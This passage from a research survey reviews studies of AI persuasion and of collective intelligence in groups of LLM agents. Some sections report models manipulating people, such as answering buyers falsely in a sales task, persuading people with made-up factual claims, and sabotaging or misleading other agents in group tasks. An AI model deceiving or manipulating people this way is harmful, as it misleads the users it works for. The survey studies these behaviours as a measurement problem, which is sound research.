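where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two tests. Two tests with reliabilities of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.25 have a corrected correlation of 0.28. Using deliberately low estimates of reliability, which give the largest correction, the researchers arrived at an average of 0.29. Noise therefore explains very little of the disagreement.

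The choice of judge and listener mattered more, but not enough to explain it. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced two of the three judged rankings almost exactly, and its ranking for Benign Request correlated with the original at 0.73. With Haiku as the listener on 20 items from each of two tests, the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83.

### What to do with a refusal

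All nine tests instruct the model to persuade, and some models refuse. Five of the seven academic studies behind the tests didn't mention refusals. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, the same as an attempt that has no effect, and then repeated the analysis without refusals.

The rule for scoring refusals can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models each receive 100 requests to persuade someone to donate. Model A refuses 60 and succeeds in 32 of the other 40, while Model B refuses none and succeeds in 50. Model B leads by 50% to 32% if refusals count as failures, but Model A leads by 80% to 50% if they are excluded.

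Scoring refusals as zero shows how often the released model persuades someone when a user tells it to. Excluding refusals shows how well the model persuades when it complies, which matters if users can get around the refusals. The second score doesn't measure ability alone, because Model A may have accepted the easier requests. If Model B succeeded on 34 of the 40 requests Model A accepted, it did better on those too, by 85% to 80%.

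Leaving out refusals and empty replies raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34, so models that refuse some tasks but not others lower the correlation by about a quarter. More than half of the increase came from leaving out Claude Fable 5.1's results on MakeMeSay, where it refused every game. Most of the rest came from MakeMePay, which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B almost always refused.

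Some models also declined without refusing outright. In False Claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false claim instead of supporting it in 64% of its paragraphs. Counting these cases along with outright refusals, models declined in 12% (EXAONE 4.0.1 32B) to 84% (Claude Fable 5.1) of their paragraphs, and those that declined more often scored lower (ρ = −0.81). When the researchers counted only paragraphs that supported the claim, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the listener 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63%. The test's average correlation with the other reliable tests also rose, from −0.26 to 0.38. As with Model A, some of GPT-5.6 Sol's lead might come from which claims it supported.

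### Why capability matters more on some tests

Refusals help explain the last column of the table. Models rarely refuse to argue for an opinion or improve a text, so scores on those tasks mostly reflect ability, and more capable models tend to score higher. On False Claim, more capable models refused more often, which lowered their ranking. MakeMePay scores showed no relationship with capability, but MakeMeSay scores did, even though Claude Fable 5.1 scored zero on that test.

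Two tests can therefore agree merely because capable models do well on both. A partial correlation removes the part that capability predicts. If c₁ and c₂ are the two tests' correlations with capability,

partial ρ = (ρ − c₁ × c₂) / √((1 − c₁²) × (1 − c₂²))

False Claim and Reduce Meat have a correlation of −0.11, and their correlations with capability are −0.57 and 0.63. Controlling for capability raises the correlation between the two tests to (−0.11 + 0.36) / 0.64, or 0.39, so among models of similar capability, those that do well on one test tend to do well on the other. The same adjustment lowers the correlation between Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat from 0.56 to about zero. The average correlation across all pairs of reliable tests falls from 0.25 to 0.15.

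Dementaviciute and colleagues consider the weak agreement between tests well supported but call their explanation for it only indicative. The five tests of rational persuasion had an average correlation of 0.56 with one another, while the three reliable manipulation tests averaged 0.03 with one another and 0.06 with the rest. The researchers tried 18 ways of grouping the tests, including this one, and after they corrected for the number of attempts, no grouping was clearly better than a random one. The labels are also debatable. Benign Request counts as rational persuasion because its goal is harmless, but its prompt offers the model 15 manipulative strategies. The researchers also shortened or changed the original tests to fit one harness, so correlations between the published versions might be higher or lower.

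### How often models manipulate

An earlier study found even less agreement between tests of manipulation. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) put six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, through 13,590 scenarios in six environments. In each environment, they ranked the models by how much each one manipulated when the prompt allowed it. The average rank correlation was 0.055 across the ten pairs of environments they compared, which excluded the sixth environment because they kept it to test a separate prediction. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least when selling products.

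With six models, a correlation of 0.4 or −0.4 between two environments could easily be chance, so the average is more informative than any single pair. The environments also measure very different behaviour. In the sales task, the score is the share of a buyer's questions that the model answers falsely or misleadingly. In a game about a shared resource, it is the share of tokens the agent keeps for itself. In a hiring committee, it is the agent's bias towards its favoured candidate in a private rating made before any discussion. Only the debate score depends on whether anyone's beliefs changed. The low correlation is therefore evidence against a general tendency to manipulate, but it provides little evidence about whether skill at manipulation carries over from one task to another.

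A model that often uses manipulative tactics may not be effective at manipulating people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro in conversations about public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. How often the model used manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour.

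### When the listener is a person

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models can persuade people. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic.

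The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, changed people's views more than every group of human persuaders:

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

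The debaters had prepared for about eight hours, chosen the issues and competed for cash prizes. Forty-three of them later practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write messages of about 50 words and wait about 90 seconds before sending each one. Without these limits, it averaged 294 words and replied almost instantly.

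The number of factual claims seems to explain much of the advantage. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when it was limited. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could barely tell when a partner was making claims up. In the earlier tests on LLM listeners, meaningless padding produced most of the effect of a longer message. For people, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words, so length may affect people and models differently.

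In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers by 7 pence. But the effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants made a new donation decision after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers showed a lasting effect. All these results come from paid participants exchanging text with strangers.

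Persuading people is also different from arguing well by formal rules. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports on 192 political debates among 13 students and nine agent set-ups. Human readers ranked all nine set-ups above every student, but the set-ups did much worse when software decided the winner by a formal theory of argument. Under the theory's rules, a speaker loses by conceding or withdrawing its main claim, so the formal ranking may partly reflect how readily a model backs down.

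### Whether a simulated listener behaves like a person

Automated tests can predict effects on people only if the simulated listener responds as people do. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) introduce PersuasionTrace, a platform that records a listener's belief after every message instead of only before and after the conversation. The persuader was GPT-5. In the conversations they sorted by pattern, 44 people barely changed their belief, while 40 changed theirs a lot early on and then partly reverted, which a rating taken only at the end would have missed.

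Moore and colleagues then compared three simulated listeners. Two were ordinary LLMs, one of which also received a description of how the relevant beliefs are connected. The third stored its beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. For this listener, software split each message into claims and adjusted the probabilities, and an LLM wrote the reply.

All three listeners, two ordinary LLMs and one Bayesian, also faced a program that only repeated that the proposition was true or false. This repetition shifted both ordinary LLMs' beliefs more than GPT-5's arguments did, but shifted the Bayesian listener's beliefs less. When the program competed against five current models, it came first with one LLM listener, second with the other, and last with the Bayesian listener. The ranking of persuaders thus depended on the listener, so the results of the nine-test comparison may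 also depend on the single model that played every listener.

The Bayesian listener isn't yet an established substitute for people. An LLM judge rated its conversations about as humanlike as real ones, but it matched real people's final beliefs only slightly more accurately than the ordinary LLMs did. Moore and colleagues call their findings provisional. They tested repetition only on simulated listeners, so it is an assumption that people would resist it.

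More direct comparisons also find differences between people and models. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people for their views before and after they read three online comments, then had six LLMs simulate each person. Given the person's real starting view, five models had no clear bias in one direction, but all six changed their views more often than people did, and by smaller steps. The models' rankings of the most convincing comments were unrelated to people's. People also disagreed widely with each other about the comments, so even a perfect simulation of the average person would have matched individuals poorly.

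Models may also disagree with people about which arguments work. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) showed eight LLMs replies from Change My View, where posters mark the replies that changed their minds. The models' agreement with the posters was between 0.08 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models agreed more with one another than with the posters. Each mark records one poster's reaction, so other people might not predict it well either. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), human readers favoured persuasive texts with emotional resonance, while LLM judges favoured structured logic.

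In a system of agents, the listener doesn't need to resemble a person, because it is a model. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) studies how agents change one another's beliefs as a subject in its own right. But a test with GPT-4.1-mini as the listener measures influence over that model, and the result may not hold for an agent that runs on another model or has access to the source documents.

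It is also unknown whether the models that persuade people best are the ones that persuade agents best. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested one model's persuasion on five people, in 50 conversations, and on simulations of those people. Average scores were similar, and scores for matched conversations correlated at 0.45 to 0.50. Because the comparison used only one persuader, it can't show whether several persuaders would rank in the same order with people as with agents.

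## What counts as collective intelligence

Persuasion tests score agents one at a time, but claims of collective intelligence are about the group. Researchers use the term for a group's ability to outperform some baseline, but disagree about which baseline to use.

The least demanding one is the group's average member. Organisational psychologists call it weak synergy when a group does better than that, and strong synergy when it matches or beats its best member. Neither standard takes account of cost. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, therefore divide the group's performance by the best a single agent can do with the same total budget:

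Γ = group's performance / single agent's best performance at equal cost

Only a Γ above 1 counts as a gain from collaboration. The single agent may spend its budget on any non-collaborative method, such as a vote among its own repeated answers. In the tests described earlier, Γ would be 0.99 for Tran and Kiela's debates with 10,000 reasoning tokens and 1.81 for Kim and colleagues' centralised groups on financial analysis. However, neither study tested every way a single agent could use the budget.

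*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010) defines collective intelligence as a group's general ability to perform a wide variety of tasks. This definition compares groups with one another, so a group can score high and still do worse than its best member.

Whether a group of agents appears collectively intelligent can depend on the baseline. In *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026), teams of three or six agents averaged 0.297 on a creativity score, compared with 0.151 for human teams. But single agents averaged between 0.253 and 0.306, depending on the model, so agents had nearly all of this advantage without working in teams.

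### One team, five baselines

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four different models, such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The members answered a question alone, discussed it for four rounds without assigned roles, and answered again. The majority's answer counted as the team's. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks.

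| Benchmark | Average member | Vote without discussion | Team after discussion | Best member | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 77.3 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 67.3 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 78.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 38.3 | 44.0 | 51.0 | 52.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 17.6 | 14.0 | 28.0 | 29.0 | 47.5 |
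| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 51.0 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 73.5 | 79.0 |

The teams beat their average member and the vote on all five benchmarks. They never matched their best member's score, but on four benchmarks the gap was two points or less, which could be chance with 100 questions. The study did not test a vote that used as much compute as the discussion.

Pappu and colleagues measure strong synergy against the last column and find shortfalls ranging from 6.3% on MMLU-Pro to 41.1% on Humanity's Last Exam. That column is a much harder standard than the best member's score, because it is the score of a team that picks the right member for each question. It also counts lucky guesses as expertise. If four agents guess independently on a question with four options, at least one is right 68% of the time.

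The paper's conclusion attributes the same range to teams that were told who the expert was, but it comes from teams that weren't told. Naming the expert on each question cut the shortfall to between 3.7 and 24.2% and lifted the teams above their best member on four of the five benchmarks. But the researchers needed the answer key to identify the experts.

### When one right member is enough

In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by how the members' contributions combine. In a disjunctive task, the group succeeds if one member finds the solution and the others recognise it. In a compensatory task, the group averages its members' estimates, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

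Suppose five agents work independently on a disjunctive task and each is right 30% of the time. The chance that at least one of them is right is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

while the chance that at least three are right, so that they form a majority, is

10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.16

The same five agents therefore hold a correct answer 83% of the time and vote for it 16% of the time. The vote does worse than a single agent, as it did on Humanity's Last Exam. (Agents with correlated errors would hold a correct answer less often.)

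To get from 16% to 83%, the group has to recognise a correct member without counting supporters, because the correct agents are outnumbered in 80% of the cases where at least one of the five is right. The simplest way to do this is to use a reliable check, such as running a program's tests. Without one, the correct member has to convince the others with an argument they can follow, or the group has to know which member to trust. According to psychological research cited by Pappu and colleagues, human groups can match their best member when they know who the expert is and the solution can be shown to be correct.

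In these experiments, teams of LLM agents often did worse than their expert member, even when they knew who the expert was. The teams in one exercise ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon, and a team's error was the total number of places by which its ranking differed from NASA's. Each team had four agents running on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both small, old models, and only one agent, the expert, received NASA's reasoning. The expert had an average error of about 15 alone. The teams had an error of 25.1 when the other agents didn't know who the expert was and 25.4 when they did.

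Teams in which all four agents had the expert's information had an error of only 16.2, so discussion alone did not cause the loss. In the transcripts, non-experts often proposed a position halfway between the expert's and their own. Teams that compromised more fell further short of the expert (r = 0.55), and teams that deferred more came closer (r = −0.44). These correlations across about 30 conversations don't prove that compromise caused the shortfall, but an automated search for better prompts also suggests that it did. The search cut the error from 23.2 to 16.8 by telling the agents to copy the expert exactly, which leaves little reason to have a team. The shortfall also grew as teams went from two to eight agents, as one would expect if each extra non-expert pulled the ranking further from the expert's.

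Compromise also has an advantage, in that the ranking barely suffered when one agent was instructed to sabotage it. In debates, by contrast, Kraidia and colleagues found that a misleading agent did considerable harm. This may be because a group can move a ranking partway towards a bad proposal but must either accept or reject a wrong answer.

### Teams of up to thirty agents

Fortuna and Bertalanič (September 2026) applied Steiner's distinction to teams of agents of increasing size in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*. They tested 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, in teams of 1 to 30 copies of the same model. The disjunctive tasks came from five benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The agents first answered alone, then revised their answers twice after reading their teammates' responses.

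On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a single agent answered 34.3% of the problems correctly, and at least one of 30 agents was right on 54.4%. Voting closed almost none of this gap. Increasing the number of voters from 2 to 30 raised accuracy by 0.3 points on GSM8K and by no more than 1.3 points on any benchmark.

This happens because adding votes makes the result more likely to be the answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. A majority vote among five copies is right 32% of the time, and adding more copies lowers that further. More votes raise accuracy on questions where the right answer is the most common one, but the copies already tended to agree on those. Fortuna and Bertalanič predicted the accuracy of the votes to within half a percentage point on average, using only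 how often each model gave each answer.

The prompts instructed models to answer before reasoning, which probably made voting look worse than it would in ordinary use. Two models reasoned first anyway and gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from a vote among 30 agents. No other model gained more than 1 point.

Revision helped far more than voting. On GSM8K, the accuracy of teams of five rose from 34.1% to 61.9%. But the gain was 26.5 points with one teammate and 26.6 with 29, so the number of teammates barely affected the gain. There was no control in which agents reconsidered their answers alone, and the second round gave most models their first chance to reason before answering. A single agent with five times as many tokens gained 12.4 points. After revision, teams of 30 did significantly worse than teams of five with six of the 13 models and significantly better with three.

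Mixed teams met the weak standard but not the strong one. The best combination of five models scored 83.2% by vote, compared with 61.0% for its average member and 86.8% for its strongest, gpt-oss-20b. Fortuna and Bertalanič chose the combination using half of the questions and tested it on the other half, so luck in the selection did not inflate its score. However, the vote counted every member equally, and giving more weight to the strongest model might have worked better.

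### Why averaging helps, and how much

On compensatory tasks, an exact identity relates the group's error to its members' errors. If n members guess x₁, …, xₙ, their mean is x̄ and the true value is t, then

(x̄ − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)²

In words, the group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the guesses. Suppose the true value is 100 and three agents guess 80, 110 and 140. Their squared errors are 400, 100 and 1,600, which average 700. Their mean guess is 110, and the squared distances from it are 900, 0 and 900, which average 600. The group's squared error is therefore

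700 − 600 = 100

which matches the mean guess of 110, ten away from the truth.

Diversity cannot be negative, so the squared error of a group's average guess is never larger than the average squared error of its members. Arithmetic therefore guarantees weak synergy on these tasks, so weak synergy is not evidence of intelligent collaboration. Strong synergy isn't guaranteed. In the example, the group only ties with its best member, who also guessed 110.

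More diversity reduces the group's error only if the average individual error rises by less than diversity does. If the third agent guesses 170 instead of 140, diversity rises from 600 to 1,400, but the average individual error rises from 700 to 1,800, so the group's error rises from 100 to 400.

A team made of copies of one model has little diversity. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave their teams 529 Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity in fields such as physics or geography. Because such guesses can be wrong by factors of thousands, they measured errors in orders of magnitude. The average error was 1.84 for one agent, 1.73 for five and 1.71 for 30. About 87% of the squared error was common to all copies of a model, so an unlimited number of copies could remove at most the other 13%.

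Different models cancelled more of one another's errors than copies of the same model did. On the Fermi questions, a team of five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had an average error of 1.45, compared with 1.95 for its average member and 1.80 for its best. On the disjunctive benchmarks, a vote among the same five models scored 2.5 points below the strongest of them. The team therefore achieved strong synergy on one type of task but not on the other. The Fermi results come from a single benchmark, in which 144 of the reference answers look implausible, but Fortuna and Bertalanič also found little benefit from extra copies when they excluded those questions.

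### Personality and the accuracy of a crowd

The identity also makes it harder to study whether a varied population is collectively smarter, because the spread of estimates is itself part of the calculation of the group's error. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, addressed this problem with 991 simulations of a 100-agent social network, covering six language models and six contested political topics. Each agent had a personality described by five traits, such as openness and agreeableness, and the simulations varied the average level of each trait and how much the agents differed. The agents read a feed, posted and followed one another. Outside the network, they privately gave their opinions and worked on estimation and decision problems with known answers.

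Societies with more varied personalities held a wider range of opinions but were less divided into separate camps, so they could count as either more or less polarised depending on the measure used. Bin Tareaf had expected less polarised societies to make worse collective judgments, but no measure of polarisation predicted worse performance.

Societies were more accurate when their agents interacted more with others who disagreed with them. Of four measures of polarisation, only this one was still associated with accuracy after adjusting for average individual error and diversity. The remaining association is hard to interpret because average individual error and diversity completely determine the squared error of an average, so a perfect adjustment would leave nothing to explain. The association also came from differences between personality mixes, not between runs with the same mix, so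 something else about those mixes could be responsible.

### A general factor for groups

Since performance varies so much between tasks, an ability that helps a group with all of them would be surprising. Woolley and colleagues looked for one in 192 groups, with 699 people in total. In their first study, 40 groups of three brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, made moral judgments, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together. At the end, each group played checkers against a computer.

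To extract a general factor, researchers put the groups' scores on each task on a common scale and calculate the correlation between every pair of tasks. Factor analysis then looks for a weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much of the variation between groups as possible. If all k tasks have the same correlation r with one another, the first factor accounts for a share of

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

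of the total variance. The average correlation in the first study was 0.28, and for five tasks the formula gives 42%, close to the 43% that Woolley and colleagues found. The second factor accounted for 18%. The 43% is less impressive than it sounds, because even five completely unrelated tasks would give 20%. When the researchers used a method that counts only the variance tasks have in common, the figure fell to 31%.

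The better evidence is that the factor predicted performance on a new task. Its correlation with success at checkers was 0.52, while the correlation for members' average intelligence was 0.18 and not statistically significant. The second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, gave similar results with a design task in place of checkers. Across both studies, the factor correlated only weakly with average intelligence (0.15). It was higher in groups whose members were better at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26) and lower in groups where a few people did most of the talking (−0.41).

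#### The dispute over the factor

Crede and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six samples in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* and found that the collective intelligence factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. They suspected that even this was inflated by groups that made little effort, since groups that score low on everything make unrelated tasks look related. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, and members of the original team have found the factor again. In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, for example, it explained 49% of the variance in groups that met in person and 41% in groups that communicated online.

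Independent researchers have had less success. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, describe one study that found no dominant factor in groups communicating by text, another in which individual intelligence explained much of the factor, and a third whose results took two factors to explain. *High-performing teams* found no significant relationship between collective intelligence and turn-taking, reading emotions or the proportion of women, all of which Woolley's team had linked to it.

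Pooling data from many studies hasn't settled whether groups have a single general factor of collective intelligence. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), which Woolley co-wrote, reports strong support for one in 22 studies with 1,356 groups. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, analysed a data set of the same size and favour a hierarchy with three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning. The choice of tasks explains some of the disagreement. Blanchard and colleagues cite a comparison of earlier studies in which the single factor appeared only for well-structured tasks, which have one correct solution. Groups that do well on one such task often do well on others, but it is still unclear how much this reflects anything beyond their members' ability.

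#### Testing for the factor in groups of agents

The same uncertainty applies to the most direct test with agents. *Identifying Collective Intelligence Factor in LLM Agent Groups* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 108 groups on five kinds of task: academic questions, mathematics, chess moves, coding and writing. The groups had three, five or eight agents and different message patterns, and the study used eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Qwen2.5 72B. The 108 results are not independent, because they come from 54 arrangements that were each run for two rounds and for three.

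The average correlation between tasks was 0.55, and the first factor explained 66.3% of the variance, well above the human figure. Zhou and colleagues also left out each of the five tasks in turn and calculated the factor from the other four. Its correlation with the omitted task was above 0.8 for three of the tasks and about 0.5 for the other two. Chess and writing were almost uncorrelated (0.09).

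However, single models show an equally strong general factor. It explained 66% of the variance in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) and 75% across 156 models and ten benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). If some models are better than others at nearly everything, groups built from the better models will be too, whether or not the agents collaborate well. Zhou and colleagues made a large general factor more likely by deliberately using models of very different strength, whereas Woolley's team assigned people to groups at random.

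Zhou and colleagues argue that collaboration matters more than the members' ability. Their best predictor of a group's factor score was whether the more capable agents had the most links to others. This accounted for more than half of the predictive importance in their statistical model, while average ability accounted for 37%. Factor scores are scaled like IQ, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Among star-shaped groups made of the same five models, scores after two rounds ranged from 86.7 to 108.4 depending on which model was in the centre, and the score was highest when the strongest model was there.

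This is useful advice for a developer deciding where to put the best model, but it is ambiguous as evidence of collective intelligence. Every other agent in a star reads the central agent's answers, so the group's score may just reflect that one model's ability. The *Superminds Test* (2026) applies Woolley's approach of structured tasks to whole societies of agents, but a larger group doesn't remove the ambiguity. To remove it, researchers would have to give each agent the same tasks alone and check whether the group factor predicts performance on a new task better than the agents' individual scores do, with the central agent's score given extra weight.

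## Pooling facts that are spread across agents

One strong agent can't account for a group's success on a test in which each agent holds facts that the others need.

Psychologists have run such tests since 1985, when Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of students to choose among candidates for student body president. Each student read only part of the information. The facts they all read favoured a weaker candidate, while the best candidate's strengths were scattered among the members. Groups tended to discuss what they all already knew and to choose badly. This kind of task is called a hidden profile, and the contract review in which no agent combined the clauses is another example. A 2012 meta-analysis, which *Consilience* (2026) summarises, found that across many studies groups talked much more about common facts than about unique ones, and found the right answer less often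 than groups whose members all had the full information.

### Three ways out of a village

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, introduced HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for LLM agents. In one of them, four agents play the leaders of a village that faces a disaster after heavy rain. They must evacuate it to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four agents know seven facts:

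- A bridge over the river leads to West City.
- A tunnel leads to East Town.
- A driveway and walking trails lead to North Hill.
- Hotels in West City are ready and have supplies.
- East Town offers shelter and volunteers.
- North Hill has a usable school, but it lacks privacy.
- A mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill.

Each agent also has one fact of its own:

| Agent | Fact that only this agent holds |
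|---|---|
| 1 | The river is just below the bridge. |
| 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water. |
| 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel. |
| 4 | A massive fire is blocking the supply truck. |

The shared facts make North Hill look like the worst choice, with the poorest shelter and one route already closed. The separate facts change this only when they are combined in pairs. The facts about the river and the dam together imply that the bridge will flood, and those about the truck and the fire imply that the tunnel is impassable. That leaves only North Hill, which can still be reached by the driveway. The group needs both pairs, because if it learns only about the flood, it will probably switch from West City to East Town.

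### What HiddenBench found

Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks by hand and adapted five from studies of human groups. GPT-4.1 wrote 200 more, and GPT-4.1 agents then answered each one without discussion, in ten sessions with all the facts and ten with only the facts an agent would hold in a group. Li and colleagues kept 57 of the 200, those the agents got right at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only some of them.

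The main experiment, published in February 2026, tested 15 models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families in ten sessions per task. The score is the share of agents that choose the right option after the discussion. Groups averaged 30.1%, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, rising from 21.7% before discussion to 67.1% after it, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 55.0%. GPT-5 nano gained nothing from discussion. Groups using GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had the largest shortfall, scoring 75 points below a single agent with all the facts. Li and colleagues conclude that individual reasoning doesn't reliably predict how well a group does. The GPT-5 results support this, although Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest both in groups and as a single agent with all the facts (98.1%).

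Li and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 to give each task it wrote at least three options, so random guessing would score at most 33.3% on those tasks. After discussion, the average group scored close to that. The agents had started at only 8 to 22%, depending on the model, because the shared facts had led them to a wrong option. The improvement might have come from groups pooling their facts on some of the tasks, but the final score is so close to chance that they might instead have lost confidence in the misleading option and guessed.

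Li and colleagues also tested 96 people on the three handwritten tasks. Participants chatted in groups of four for 15 minutes and earned money for correct answers.

| Percentage correct | Before discussion | After discussion | With all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1 agents | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |

People did worse than GPT-4.1 on the tasks when they had all the facts, but they were better at pooling them. Discussion closed 54% of the gap between the first and last columns for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. It closed 59% of the gap for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the full benchmark, so the human advantage over GPT-4.1 may not extend to better models.

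Larger groups did worse, again with GPT-4.1:

| Agents | Tasks | Before discussion (%) | After discussion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 16.7 | 51.4 |
| 4 | 58 | 7.2 | 32.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 11.6 | 18.0 |
| 6 | 5 | 8.7 | 28.3 |
| 7 | 5 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The decline could occur even if agents behave the same way in small and large groups. GPT-4.1 was told to write tasks that gave each agent one private fact and made every fact necessary. If each agent independently has an 80% chance of mentioning its fact, a group of three will share all its facts 51% of the time (0.8³) and a group of seven only 21% (0.8⁷). The larger groups also worked on different tasks, and there were only five tasks for each group size.

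### Failing to ask or failing to tell

Li and colleagues argue that agents can use facts once someone states them, but don't consider what others might know and haven't said. They tested several changes on the three handwritten tasks, all with GPT-4.1:

| Change to the discussion | Correct afterwards (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3 |
| Agents learn that their information differs | 36.7 |
| Agents receive an instruction to share all their information | 46.7 |
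| One of the four agents argues against the others | 49.2 |
| An extra agent summarises what has been said in each round | 10.0 |
| Every agent must state all its facts in the first round | 96.7 |

The last row strongly supports the first half of the diagnosis. Once every fact had been shared, the agents nearly always combined them correctly. They scored higher than the 73.3% that GPT-4.1 reached alone with all the facts, so discussion seems to have helped once no facts were left to share. The summaries, in contrast, could only repeat what agents had already said.

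The evidence that agents fail because they don't ask is weaker. It comes mainly from transcripts, in which the better models noted when a point was new to them and asked for more, while the worse ones agreed early. But agents don't need to ask anything in the evacuation task, because each could simply list its eight facts.

HiddenBench gave agents little reason to share the facts that only they had. The standard prompt didn't tell them that their information differed, so they couldn't know that one of their eight facts was unique, let alone which one. It also told them to keep each message to one or two sentences. An agent with room for two facts will naturally pick those that support its preferred option, and these are mostly facts that everyone has. Other tests give agents more warning, such as *CollabSim* (2026), whose hidden-profile prompt tells them that other participants may have information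 they lack. Adding this to the HiddenBench prompt closed about a quarter of the gap to an agent with all the facts, and an instruction to share everything closed about half. The default score therefore measures whether agents suspect, without being told, that their information differs as much as whether they can pool facts.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, show more directly when asking helps. In their lookup task, one agent has a table of yes-or-no decisions and another knows which entry matters. With only 64 tokens for messages, Qwen agents got all 100 cases right when the second agent asked first, compared with 74 when the first agent sent as many entries as would fit. Asking made no difference when both agents knew which entry mattered, or when software compressed tables of up to 64 entries enough to send them whole. Asking therefore helps when an agent has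 more information than it can send and can't tell which part is relevant. An agent can send eight short facts in full unless it is limited to two sentences.

Agents also lose information when they exchange opinions instead of facts. In another of Chu and Shen's examples, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the supplier delivered. Both correctly put the chance of a match at 50%. They learn nothing from exchanging these estimates, but if they exchange the connector types, they can see whether the two match. In 60 cases built on this idea, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 right answers, and passing on the specifications gave all 60. Agents can lose information in the same way in a discussion where they mostly say which town they prefer.

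### When the rare fact is always the useful one

GPT-4.1 helped select the tasks, which could have made HiddenBench unfair to GPT-4.1, or easier for it than for other models when all the facts are available. Neither effect seems large enough to explain the results, since no model scored above 22% before discussion and most scored above 80% with all the facts. The filter also didn't use discussion results, so it didn't select for tasks on which groups fail. But because it selected tasks on which private facts make an extreme difference, the 50-point gap doesn't show how much ordinary teams lose.

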